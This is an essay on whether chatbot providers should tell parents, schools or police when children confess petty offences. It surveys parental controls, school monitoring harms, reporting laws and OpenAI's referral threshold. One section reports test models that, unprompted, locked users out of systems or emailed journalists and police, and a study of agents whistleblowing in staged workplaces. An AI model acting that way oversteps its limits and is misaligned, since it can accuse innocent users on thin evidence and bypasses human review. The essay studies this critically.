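For supervised accounts of children under 13, a parent must switch Gemini on and can switch it off, and Google emails the parent when the child first uses it. Google's guide for parents doesn't mention alerts about what the child writes. It advises parents to teach children not to discuss personal problems or secrets with Gemini. This is sensible, but many children evidently do discuss such things with chatbots.

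Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18 users on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Character.AI's weekly report for parents covers how much time a teenager spends there and which characters they use. Teenagers who switch the report on see a notice that "your chat content will stay private", according to Futurism. In *Expanding Our In-App Parental Tools*, Snap announced that parents could stop Snapchat's My AI from replying to their teenager. Snap also shows parents how much time their teenager spends on each part of the app.

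| Service | What a parent can see or control | Alerts about what the child wrote |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings and hours of use | Self-harm, disordered eating, ban for violence |
| Meta AI | Topics from the past week, time limits | Suicide and self-harm |
| Gemini, supervised under-13s | Access on or off, email at first use | None described |
| Character.AI | Time spent and characters used | None described |
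| Snapchat's My AI | Whether it replies, time spent by feature | None described |

Parents who want to know more can install monitoring software. Bark sells families and schools a tool that scans what children type into Gemini on computers and Chromebooks. Bark's *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026) lists substance use among the concerns it detects, so message B could trigger an alert. If a child tells Gemini about drinking four beers, a parent or school may therefore be more likely to find out through Bark than through Google.

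### Do the alerts arrive?

The Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment is the most detailed test of ChatGPT's alerts. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, roughly half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. For a separate test of the alerts, they created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as one of four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from a few minutes to an hour and openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but none produced an alert.

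The testers did receive four alerts during several weeks of other testing. Before the launch, one account produced two, which arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account produced two within an hour of testing on those subjects. Neither later alert included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't have told whether it took place that morning or the previous night. By comparison, the Institute had tested mental health apps for teenagers that phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

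The Institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a teenager's messages are. OpenAI disputes this, saying that linking accounts can take several hours and that much of the testing happened before the links were complete (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The Institute then checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

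The accounts linked for longer are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but "some" and "others" could mean almost any split among a dozen accounts. The four successful alerts came from accounts that had been linked for weeks and also had weeks of sensitive conversations, so either could explain the alerts. Testers could separate the two factors by linking an account, using it only for homework for a month, and then disclosing a crisis.

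ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media, the Institute's parent organisation, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. That is a reason to read its work carefully, but the funding is unlikely to explain why it judged OpenAI harshly.

The test of accounts registered to adults was also too short to show that they would never move to the teen version. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved, but OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, with some weaker protections in the meantime. Two weeks is still a long time for a 13-year-old in trouble, and no parent can get an alert while OpenAI treats the account as an adult's.

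Parents who receive no alert may wrongly assume that their child isn't in trouble. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney, who expects parents to conclude from the announcements that "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". Even if every alert worked perfectly, parents would not be told about a child who shoplifts every weekend.

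Most parents may never link an account. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Engadget that parents overwhelmingly don't use parental controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. He wanted OpenAI to test whether alerts leave teenagers better off, as well as whether they flag the right conversations. If nobody knows whether suicide alerts help teenagers, there is little basis for assuming that alerts about underage drinking would.

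### When the school finds out

A parent can ground a child, but a school can suspend a pupil, record the incident or call in a police officer, who may already be in the building. Schools get alerts from monitoring software on school accounts and devices, not from OpenAI. Thousands of American school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert.

Lurye (2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of alerts from the monitoring software Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas, in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Over ten months, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. One pupil set off the software while editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". After Gaggle deleted a photography class's original pictures,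 the class had to explain to the principal that the pictures contained no nudity.

School officials in Lawrence say that the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A district could reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms to catch such threats, but they would be much harder to justify to catch pupils who drink. Messages about petty offences would probably be even easier to misread. For example, message C, "We lift stuff every weekend", is only one word different from "We lift every weekend", which is about a gym.

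False alarms can also do serious harm. In Tennessee in 2023, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and ordered a psychological evaluation.

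Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. A provider that alerts a school doesn't control what happens next, and sometimes the school doesn't either. Lurye also describes a girl in Florida who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's detection software flagged the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours.

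Even a well-meant alert can put a pupil in hospital against their will. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those pupils may have needed urgent care, but a lawyer for the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

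None of these pupils had admitted to a petty offence, but an alert about a stolen lipstick would go to the same staff and could lead to the same kind of overreaction. A theft from a high-street shop is also not obviously the school's business. An American pupil who drank at a Saturday party could lose a place on a sports team for it, without the school learning anything about how to keep the pupil safe.

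Some children can't safely raise a problem at home, and a teacher or counsellor may then be the only adult who can help. This is the best reason to involve a school. But the assistant can suggest that the child choose a teacher they trust, whereas an alert goes to whoever handles the software's warnings, who may never have met the child.

### Why parents might deserve to know

Parents are legally responsible for their children in ways that an AI company is not. In England, if a court fines a child under 16 or orders compensation, it must normally make the parent pay. Many American states also make parents liable for some of what their children damage or steal. It seems unfair to hold parents responsible for behaviour that the company knows about and they don't.

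Parents are also better placed to act than an assistant. An assistant has one sentence about a lipstick, while a mother may know that it is the third new lipstick this month and that her daughter has fallen in with an older group. The mother can drive her daughter to the shop, lend her the money or stop the Saturday trips. For B, a parent can find out who gave a 13-year-old four beers.

Supporters of alerts could compare the provider to a neighbour, since most parents would want a neighbour to tell them if their 13-year-old had come home drunk. But a neighbour has seen the child, knows something about the family and can choose a good moment to mention it. The provider has only an unverified message, possibly from a sister using the same tablet, and its notification might reach the parents at a bad moment.

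These arguments are strongest for C, because a parent could interrupt a weekly habit before the police get involved. A parent can do little about one stolen lipstick that the child already regrets.

### Violent homes and the child's own privacy

The most serious objection to alerting parents is that some will hurt the child. One of the Institute's four invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, had lost her mother and lived with an abusive father. The Institute understandably counted the lack of an alert about her as a failure, since she was planning suicide. But an alert might have gone to her father, whom she feared. In one message, the testers wrote as Amara that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

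A provider can argue that telling a bad parent is better than telling nobody when a child may be about to die, but not when the child has stolen a lipstick. No benefit from a parent knowing about a petty theft justifies a beating, and the provider can't reliably tell which homes are violent. Linked accounts offer some protection because the child has to accept the invitation. But a child with a controlling father may not feel able to refuse, and if the child unlinks later, ChatGPT notifies him.

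Alerts about petty offences would also produce many mistakes. Suppose that one in ten thousand of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million under-18 users admitted to a petty offence each week, the same invented rate as before, and that all of them had linked a parent. If false alarms were as common as in Lawrence, the system would flag nearly 20,000 harmless chats in addition to the 10,000 admissions. OpenAI could have staff check the alerts first, but strangers would then be reading almost 30,000 children's conversations a week to look for petty offences.

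The objection with the most research behind it is that telling parents or schools makes teenagers less candid, though that research comes from clinics, not chatbots. Parents know about their teenagers' lives mostly because the teenagers tell them, and an alert could make teenagers less willing to tell their parents things.

Children also have an interest in privacy, whether or not exposure harms them. Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects them from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy and correspondence. Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' right and duty to guide the child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the convention advised that parents' monitoring of children online should be proportionate and take account of those capacities. The convention binds governments, not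 companies, and the United States has never ratified it.

In the English case *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords similarly held that a doctor could give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without telling her parents, if she understood it well enough. The judges reasoned that parental rights exist for the child's benefit and shrink as the child matures. Under the UK children's code, online services that let parents monitor a child's activity should give the child an obvious sign when this is happening. Meta's shared list of topics comes close to meeting this standard, whereas a secret alert about shoplifting would not.

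None of this gives a child an absolute right to keep secrets from a parent. A provider's rule that it will tell parents when a child's life is at risk easily passes a proportionality test. Telling them about every petty offence is harder to justify, because it treats a 17-year-old and a 7-year-old alike and passes on information that may mainly be used to punish the child.

### Message B at 13 and at 17

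Suppose the writer of B is 13, has given her real age and has linked her account to her mother's. The case for alerting her mother is then about as strong as it can be for a petty offence. Very few 13-year-olds drink four beers, somebody probably supplied the beer, and her mother can look after her.

But an alert would add little if she writes the next morning, when she has a headache and is about to see her mother anyway. If OpenAI met its one-hour target, the notification might arrive during breakfast, while she was working up the courage to tell her mother herself.

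If a teenage girl is writing at night while still drunk, waking a parent is faster than emailing one who is asleep. An alert would be most useful if she kept vomiting, seemed confused and refused to wake anyone. OpenAI's three triggers for alerts don't clearly cover this, because she isn't harming herself deliberately, shows no sign of an eating disorder and hasn't threatened anybody. A trigger for urgent medical danger would protect her better than one for underage drinking. The alert could say that she might be seriously ill, without mentioning an offence.

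The case for telling the mother is much weaker if the user is 17. Drinking is common at that age and legal in some countries, and the link between the accounts will end within months. The mother may still have good reasons to object to the drinking, but a 17-year-old can understand the risks well enough to have a stronger claim to privacy.

A 17-year-old can also unlink the account in a few seconds. The mother would find out, but she would no longer receive any alerts, including the most important ones, about self-harm. If OpenAI began telling parents about beer drinking, some teenagers would unlink their accounts for that reason. A narrow list of triggers therefore protects parents' access to alerts about suicide as well as the privacy of teenagers who drink.

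OpenAI could also let teenagers choose which adult receives alerts. Users aged 18 or over can name a Trusted Contact, whom OpenAI can notify about a serious suicide concern, but a teenager's alerts go only to the linked parent or guardian. A 17-year-old with a violent father might accept alerts to an aunt or an adult sister, and would be safer with that than with no linked adult.

The hardest version of B is a 13-year-old who writes that she gets drunk every weekend. OpenAI already alerts parents to disordered eating because it can damage a child's health over time, and regular heavy drinking at 13 can do that too. An alert about the drinking would be defensible if a reviewer had read the conversations and found a continuing danger. The provider should tell her before sending it, as a good school counsellor would, and give her a day to talk to her mother herself unless she needs help sooner.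 If she says she is afraid to go home, the provider shouldn't send the alert there.

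## Reporting to the police: duties, permissions and company thresholds

A duty to report requires a provider to tell the police about an offence. A permission lets the provider decide whether to tell them, and the rule it uses to decide is its threshold. Almost no duty covers the stolen lipstick in message A, but several permissions might, so the main thing keeping the message from the police is company policy, which can change much faster than the law.

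### When the law requires a report

In the United States and Britain, it generally isn't a crime to keep quiet about someone else's crime. A friend who hears about the lipstick doesn't have to report it, and neither does a company.

Misprision of felony is still an offence under American federal law, but a person commits it only if they know about a federal felony, fail to report it and take some active step to conceal it. Stealing one lipstick is not a felony, and it is normally a matter for state law. England and Wales abolished the offence in 1967, and Parliament has since created narrower duties, such as passing on information that could prevent a terrorist attack.

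Ohio and Northern Ireland go further. In Ohio it is an offence to knowingly fail to report a felony, though theft only becomes a felony there at $1,000. In Northern Ireland, anyone who believes that someone has committed an offence that carries five years or more in prison, and has information likely to help catch or convict that person, must tell the police within a reasonable time unless they have a reasonable excuse. Theft carries up to ten years there, whatever the goods are worth, so if the writer of A lives in Belfast, the duty could apply to an OpenAI reviewer who reads the message and believes it. Prosecutions for failing to report are rare, and one over a lipstick seems very unlikely.

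American providers are under a much stricter duty when they learn of child sexual abuse material on their services. They must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require them to search for the material, partly because a court might treat companies forced to search as agents of the state, who would need a warrant. Many companies search voluntarily. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

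This duty can apply to an under-18 user's own admission. Suppose a 15-year-old uploads a nude photo of herself and asks what to do now that her ex-boyfriend has a copy. She may have broken the law by making and sending the picture, and the provider may have to report it even though the law is meant to protect her.

Every American state also requires certain people, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and some states extend the duty to everyone. These laws cover children as victims, so they don't require a teacher to report a pupil for shoplifting. But a teacher who reads message C on a classroom laptop and learns that an adult is sending the children into the shops may have to report the adult.

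Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. ChatGPT fits the definition in that it stores chats for its users, but it also writes the replies, and how far the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. OpenAI publishes a transparency report under the Act, so it evidently accepts that some of its service is covered.

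Article 18 also covers crimes that have already happened. Stealing a lipstick endangers nobody, but the writer of B might add, "and then I drove home", which would suggest drink-driving, and that does endanger people. But the Act's preamble gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples, so a regulator is unlikely to expect a report about one drive home last month.

| Duty | Who must report | Does it cover petty offences? |
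|---|---|---|
| US misprision of felony | Anyone who conceals a federal felony | No |
| Ohio's duty to report felonies | Anyone who knows of one | No, theft must reach $1,000 |
| Northern Ireland's duty to inform police | Anyone with useful information about an offence carrying five years or more | Theft yes, on its wording |
| US duty on child sexual abuse material | Online providers | Only a teenager's own images |
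| US child abuse reporting | Teachers, doctors and others | No, the child is the victim |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | No, unless someone's life or safety is at risk |

### When the law allows a report

The Stored Communications Act, which limits how American police obtain chats from a provider, also limits what a provider can volunteer. A company that falls under the Act may not give the police the content of a user's communications unless an exception applies. Four exceptions matter here:

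- Emergency: the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.
- Inadvertent discovery: the provider came across the content by accident, and it appears to relate to a crime.
- Consent: the user agreed to the disclosure.
- Self-protection: the provider needs to disclose the content to protect its own rights or property.

The emergency exception can't cover the theft of a lipstick. The exception for inadvertent discovery has no minimum seriousness, so as worded it would let an engineer who came across message A while fixing a fault send it to the police. A provider whose classifiers look for illicit activity would struggle to argue that the same discovery was accidental, so the permission is widest for companies that don't look for such activity.

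The exception also covers only the content of messages. The Act's separate list of exceptions for account details includes emergencies but not accidental discovery of a crime. So the engineer could apparently send the police a confession to stealing a lipstick, but not the name of the person who wrote it.

Consent could leave companies with little need for the other exceptions. OpenAI has argued in a privacy lawsuit that its terms tell users it may disclose their prompts. If courts accepted that argument for disclosures to the police, a company could expand what it may disclose by rewriting its terms, although a 15-year-old's click on "I agree" is weak consent.

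All this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for services that store or process data for customers. A chatbot is closer to a processing service. But the Act protects data held by such a service only if the provider isn't authorised to access the content for purposes other than storing or processing it, and training new models may count as one. If the Act doesn't apply, neither does the federal ban on volunteering chats to the police, and a company may report whatever its own promises and other laws allow.

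Canada's federal privacy law is more permissive, letting a company tell a government institution, on its own initiative, about information that it reasonably believes relates to a breach of the law. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies use personal data when necessary to detect or prevent crime, without the usual requirement to weigh that use against the person's interests. Neither law is limited to serious crime, so a provider could probably report a Canadian shoplifter legally.

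### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI described its threshold in an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might refer the case to the police. It did not refer users at risk of harming only themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the police. Its automated system had flagged the account, and staff had debated whether to report it. OpenAI later faced more criticism for this decision than for any other. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Canadian police, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026, then took her own life. She was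 18, so she may have been under 18 when OpenAI reviewed her chats.

OpenAI explained that it had not identified credible and imminent planning. It also worried about "over-enforcement", such as police turning up unannounced at a young person's door. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) concede that this worry is not entirely unreasonable. They object that a company in San Francisco weighed it alone, under rules no Canadian regulator had seen.

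On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account it had banned in June. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

OpenAI's work on the looser criteria seems to have begun before the shooting, although the shooting is often treated as their cause. O'Leary dated that work, done with outside experts, to "several months ago". The meeting with ministers also led OpenAI to promise direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Those reviews could affect many more people than the referral rule does. If OpenAI lowers the level at which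 software flags a chat, its staff will read more chats, even if they refer no more of them to the police.

In its April statement, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when there is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In August, it had written only that it may notify them, and the test had included the words "serious" and "physical". OpenAI almost certainly didn't mean the new test to cover shoplifting, since the whole statement is about violence and reserves in-depth investigation for potentially serious harm. But only this context protects shoplifters, because "harm to others", read literally, could include a shop's loss of a lipstick.

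On 30 October, OpenAI gave its first figure for law enforcement referrals, saying it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell whether referrals have risen since Tumbler Ridge, though they probably have. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI did not break the figure down by outcome or place, but linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference.

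Two hundred referrals in three months is about two a day, from a service with roughly a billion users. OpenAI makes some 300 times as many reports of child sexual abuse material. Governments asked it for the content of chats only 146 times in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI now seems to contact the police about users' conversations more often than the police request them with a warrant.

The company has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. The report is due to include anonymised examples. The most useful addition for under-18 users would be a count of referrals by age and type of offence.

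### What Anthropic and Google allow themselves

Anthropic and Google have reserved broad rights to disclose users' data. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed disclosure where necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else, and to protect against fraud. Google's general privacy policy allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to prevent harm to the "rights, property or safety" of Google, its users or the public, as far as the law permits.

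Google's clause could cover message A, because a lipstick is property, but that doesn't mean Google reports shoplifters. Lawyers write these clauses to keep options open, and Google's own examples of emergencies in which it may give information to a government agency include bomb threats, school shootings and kidnappings. A worried teenager can learn very little from the clauses about what the company will do. OpenAI's published threshold is more informative, though loosely worded.

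### What Canada is proposing

After the shooting, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, backed a national threshold for AI companies to report users who plot or threaten violence. Emily Laidlaw, a cybersecurity law specialist at the University of Calgary, told the Canadian Press that a reporting law would be hard to draft. In the interview, which the radio station CKOM published, she argued that police should hear about real concerns for people's safety even when the threat isn't imminent. But she said a law requiring companies to report every suspicion would be "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the volume and companies would report a lot of harmless behaviour.

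Laidlaw also thought a legal minimum would probably differ little from OpenAI's existing policy. If she is right, such a minimum might not have led to a report about Van Rootselaar. The federal government considered some form of police reporting for online services in 2021 but dropped it after heavy opposition.

Owen and Hayes opposed making police reporting the centre of a new law because such a law would require companies to watch and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and would start to work only when harm was already close. They wanted a regulator with the power to see how companies flag chats and when they escalate them.

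The government's bill is closer to their proposal than to Eby's. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in June as the Safe Social Media Act, would not require chatbot providers to notify the police. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. Providers would also have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious bodily harm, along with the number of notifications and the circumstances of each. The public version would omit those circumstances.

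Shoplifting and underage drinking fall outside all of these provisions. The bill lets the government add measures by regulation for users who express an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure others, and these could include a duty to notify the police. Any such regulation would still have to concern death, self-harm or serious injury. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

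Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, expects the bill to increase reporting anyway. He argues in the Epoch Times that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue will push companies to pass false alarms to the police out of caution. He also reads the rule on crisis services as a requirement to refer conversations, possibly to the police. That reading is wrong, or at least strained, because the bill has the chatbot direct the user to the service and doesn't require the provider to send anything. His point about incentives is stronger, because once companies must disclose how often they notify the police, a company that rarely does so will find it harder to defend itself after the next attack.

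British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September there were new reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). As of 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed.

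### When the model contacts the police itself

In all of these cases, people at the company decide whether to make a referral. A model that a company has connected to email could in principle bypass them and email the police itself.

In Anthropic's tests before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. It did so when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line and an instruction to take initiative. Anthropic had not trained it to do this and presented the behaviour as a risk, since a model with incomplete or misleading evidence could accuse innocent people.

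OpenAI and Anthropic both now tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model must not make enforcing laws or morality a goal of its own, and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once a model has exhausted other options. But for now it wants Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as basically ruled out, because it doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

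In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how often models report misconduct without being asked. They gave models routine tasks in staged workplaces where the files contained signs of misconduct, along with tools for contacting people outside. The rate of reporting varied widely between model families. It rose substantially when the instructions urged the model to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the model had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

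The scenarios involved suspected misconduct in organisations, so the rates can't be applied to a teenager who admits to stealing a lipstick. The effect of the instructions should still concern anyone who builds apps for young people. A company might give a homework assistant access to a school's email system and tell it to "always do the right thing and protect children". The company would probably mean that the assistant should be kind, but judging by this experiment, the instruction could also make it more likely to email the head teacher about message C. It would be safer to give the assistant no way to contact anyone, or to require a person to approve each message.

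A company's referral has safeguards that a model's own report lacks. A reviewer can look at the user's earlier chats, ask a colleague, consult a lawyer about the Stored Communications Act and wait an hour before deciding. The company is also accountable for the decision. A model acting alone may have only one conversation to go on, and the user may have made up the admission to see what the model would do.

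### Could reporting spread to petty offences?

Within about a year, OpenAI loosened its threshold for reporting violence to the police. Someone who has admitted to shoplifting might reasonably wonder whether the company will also start reporting more kinds of offence.

Public pressure also pushes companies to report more and gives them almost no reason to report less. A company that fails to report a killer faces lawsuits and summonses from ministers, while an unnecessary police visit to a child's home rarely makes the news. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that relatives of the Tumbler Ridge victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries.

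OpenAI also already has classifiers that look for illicit activity, reviewers who read what the classifiers flag, and contacts in the police. Extending this system to theft would take far less work than building it from nothing. OpenAI has already widened its alerts to parents in this way, from self-harm in 2025 to bans for violence and eating disorders in 2026. That change added new kinds of harm, rather than only loosening the standard of proof for self-harm.

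The strongest evidence that reporting would not spread to minor offences is the history of reporting child sexual abuse material. American providers have had to report it since the late 1990s, and large companies have scanned for it since about 2009. Their email and storage services must hold millions of messages about shoplifting, cannabis and underage drinking, yet no major provider is known to report those routinely. Congress did extend the duty in 2024, but to child sex trafficking and enticing children into sexual activity, which are crimes of similar gravity.

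OpenAI's changes to its police threshold fit the same pattern. They affect how sure the company must be that violence is coming, but the threshold has always covered only violence. Canada's bill, a direct result of political anger over Tumbler Ridge, is also limited to death and serious bodily harm.

The number of admissions is another obstacle to reporting. At the invented rate used earlier, one admission of a petty offence a week for every ten thousand users, ChatGPT would receive about 1.3 million in a quarter. If OpenAI reported them all, it would make more than 6,000 times as many referrals as it did in the third quarter of 2026. The police would ignore nearly all of them, and might miss the few about violence. OpenAI would also lose users to its competitors once people found out, and that risk probably protects users who admit to shoplifting more than its policies do.

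Companies therefore seem unlikely to deliberately adopt a policy of reporting stolen lipsticks. It is easier to imagine them extending reporting to offences closer to violence, such as arson, stalking or selling weapons, because they could present the change as a small step. Of the three messages, C is the most likely to become reportable. If shops persuaded a government to treat group shoplifting as organised crime, a provider might come under pressure to report groups that steal every weekend, whose members would include some 14-year-olds.

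The police can also learn of petty offences through a referral about something else. Suppose a 16-year-old writes message C and then adds that he is going to stab the security guard who caught his friend. A reviewer could reasonably refer the threat, but attaching the whole conversation would also give the police a confession to months of theft, which they could investigate even if he made the threat only in anger. This will happen more often if companies loosen the threshold for referring threats of violence. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers only communications relating to the emergency, so OpenAI should send the threat and whatever the police need to assess it, and leave out the shoplifting unless it helps to explain the danger.

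## Whether reporting petty offences would do good

A provider could probably find a law that allowed it to tell the police about the lipstick in message A, but that doesn't mean the report would help anybody. The case for reporting has three premises: shops lose real money to theft, catching young offenders early prevents worse offences, and a company that knows about an offence and stays silent shares the blame.

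### What the shop would gain

Theft does harm shops. *The Crime Report 2026* (Association of Convenience Stores, 2026) estimates that thieves stole from British convenience stores 5.8 million times in a year. Crime of all kinds cost the average store £7,137, a large sum for a corner shop, and encounters with thieves are among the most common triggers for violence against staff.

A stolen lipstick is a small part of what retailers lose to theft. Sims reports in *Security Matters* that the British Retail Consortium (BRC), a trade body for larger retailers, put detected thefts at 5.5 million and losses at nearly £400 million, or a little over £70 per theft.

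Shops would probably welcome more reports, since the BRC (2026) wants its members to report every incident. In March 2026 Parliament was close to passing a bill that would stop treating thefts under £200 as "low level", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *BRC Opinium crime research*. But shops already know about millions of thefts they don't report, mostly because reporting takes time and they doubt the police will follow up. Of the shop thefts police do record, only about one in five leads to a charge.

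A shop that reports a theft can usually give the police a date, an item and perhaps some footage. An AI provider could name a suspect, but not the shop or the exact date. If a user admitted to stealing a lipstick, the police would have to find out which of several thousand shops had lost one that week, and even then the shop might never be repaid. It is more likely to get its money if the assistant persuades the user to post the cash.

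### Does catching them early help?

In *What Really Works Against Youth Crime?*, Doleac (2025) makes the best case for stepping in early. Research shows that swift and certain punishment deters crime far better than severe punishment, especially among impulsive teenagers. If providers reported admissions, more young thieves would get caught.

If ChatGPT reported petty offences, teenagers would get caught because they confessed. A 15-year-old who hears about the policy can avoid punishment by not stealing or by not telling ChatGPT, and the second is much easier. The policy would therefore mostly deter teenagers from confiding.

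Early contact with a court might still do some good by frightening young offenders or getting them help. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2013) mentions two Pennsylvania studies in which young people whom a juvenile court found guilty earlier were less likely to have an adult conviction. Those studies tracked only young people who went to court, so they can't show that going to court is better than avoiding it.

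Petrosino's team pooled 29 randomised trials with 7,304 young people in a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that summarises research on social policy. Each trial randomly assigned young people either to continue through the justice system or to leave it, with or without services such as family counselling. The table gives standardised differences, where a negative number means that those who continued through the system did worse.

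| Outcome | Trials | Effect of formal processing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 (−0.22 to 0.02) |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.04) |
| Number of offences | 7 | −0.23 (−0.41 to −0.06) |
| Severity of offences | 9 | −0.14 (−0.33 to 0.05) |
| Self-reported offending | 5 | −0.15 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

The harm is small and somewhat uncertain, since three of the five intervals include zero, but nothing here suggests that prosecution reduces offending. Prosecution made almost no difference to how many young people reoffended compared with letting them go (−0.04), and it did worse than diversion with services (−0.16). About three quarters of the trials date from before 1990.

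In *Crossroads in juvenile justice*, Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues (2020) followed 1,216 American boys aged 13 to 17 for five years after a first arrest for an offence such as theft or assault. They chose charges that courts had handled formally about half the time. Boys whose cases were handled formally went before a judge, while the others typically had a few months of informal supervision and perhaps wrote an apology or did community service.

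| Within five years | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 60% | 43% |
| Locked up at least once | 28% | 17% |
| Finished high school | 71% | 78% |

Officials chose who went to court, so Cauffman and colleagues weighted the data to balance the groups on earlier offending, family, neighbourhood and many other factors, but they could not balance the groups on anything they hadn't measured. The two groups reported about the same amount of offending overall, although the boys who saw a judge reported more violence. Closer police attention to those boys may therefore explain part of the gap in arrests.

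Newer research on diversion has had mostly similar results. In *Informal approaches to Pre-court diversion*, Keenan, Hedges and colleagues (2025) found about 30 percent less offending after informal diversion, with the best results for first contacts and minor offences. They rated their confidence in this finding as low. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Tackling inconsistency in diversion* describes a study of more than 260,000 Metropolitan Police records. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study found that 4.5 percent of diverted children reoffended within six months, compared with 8.2 percent of those who weren't diverted.

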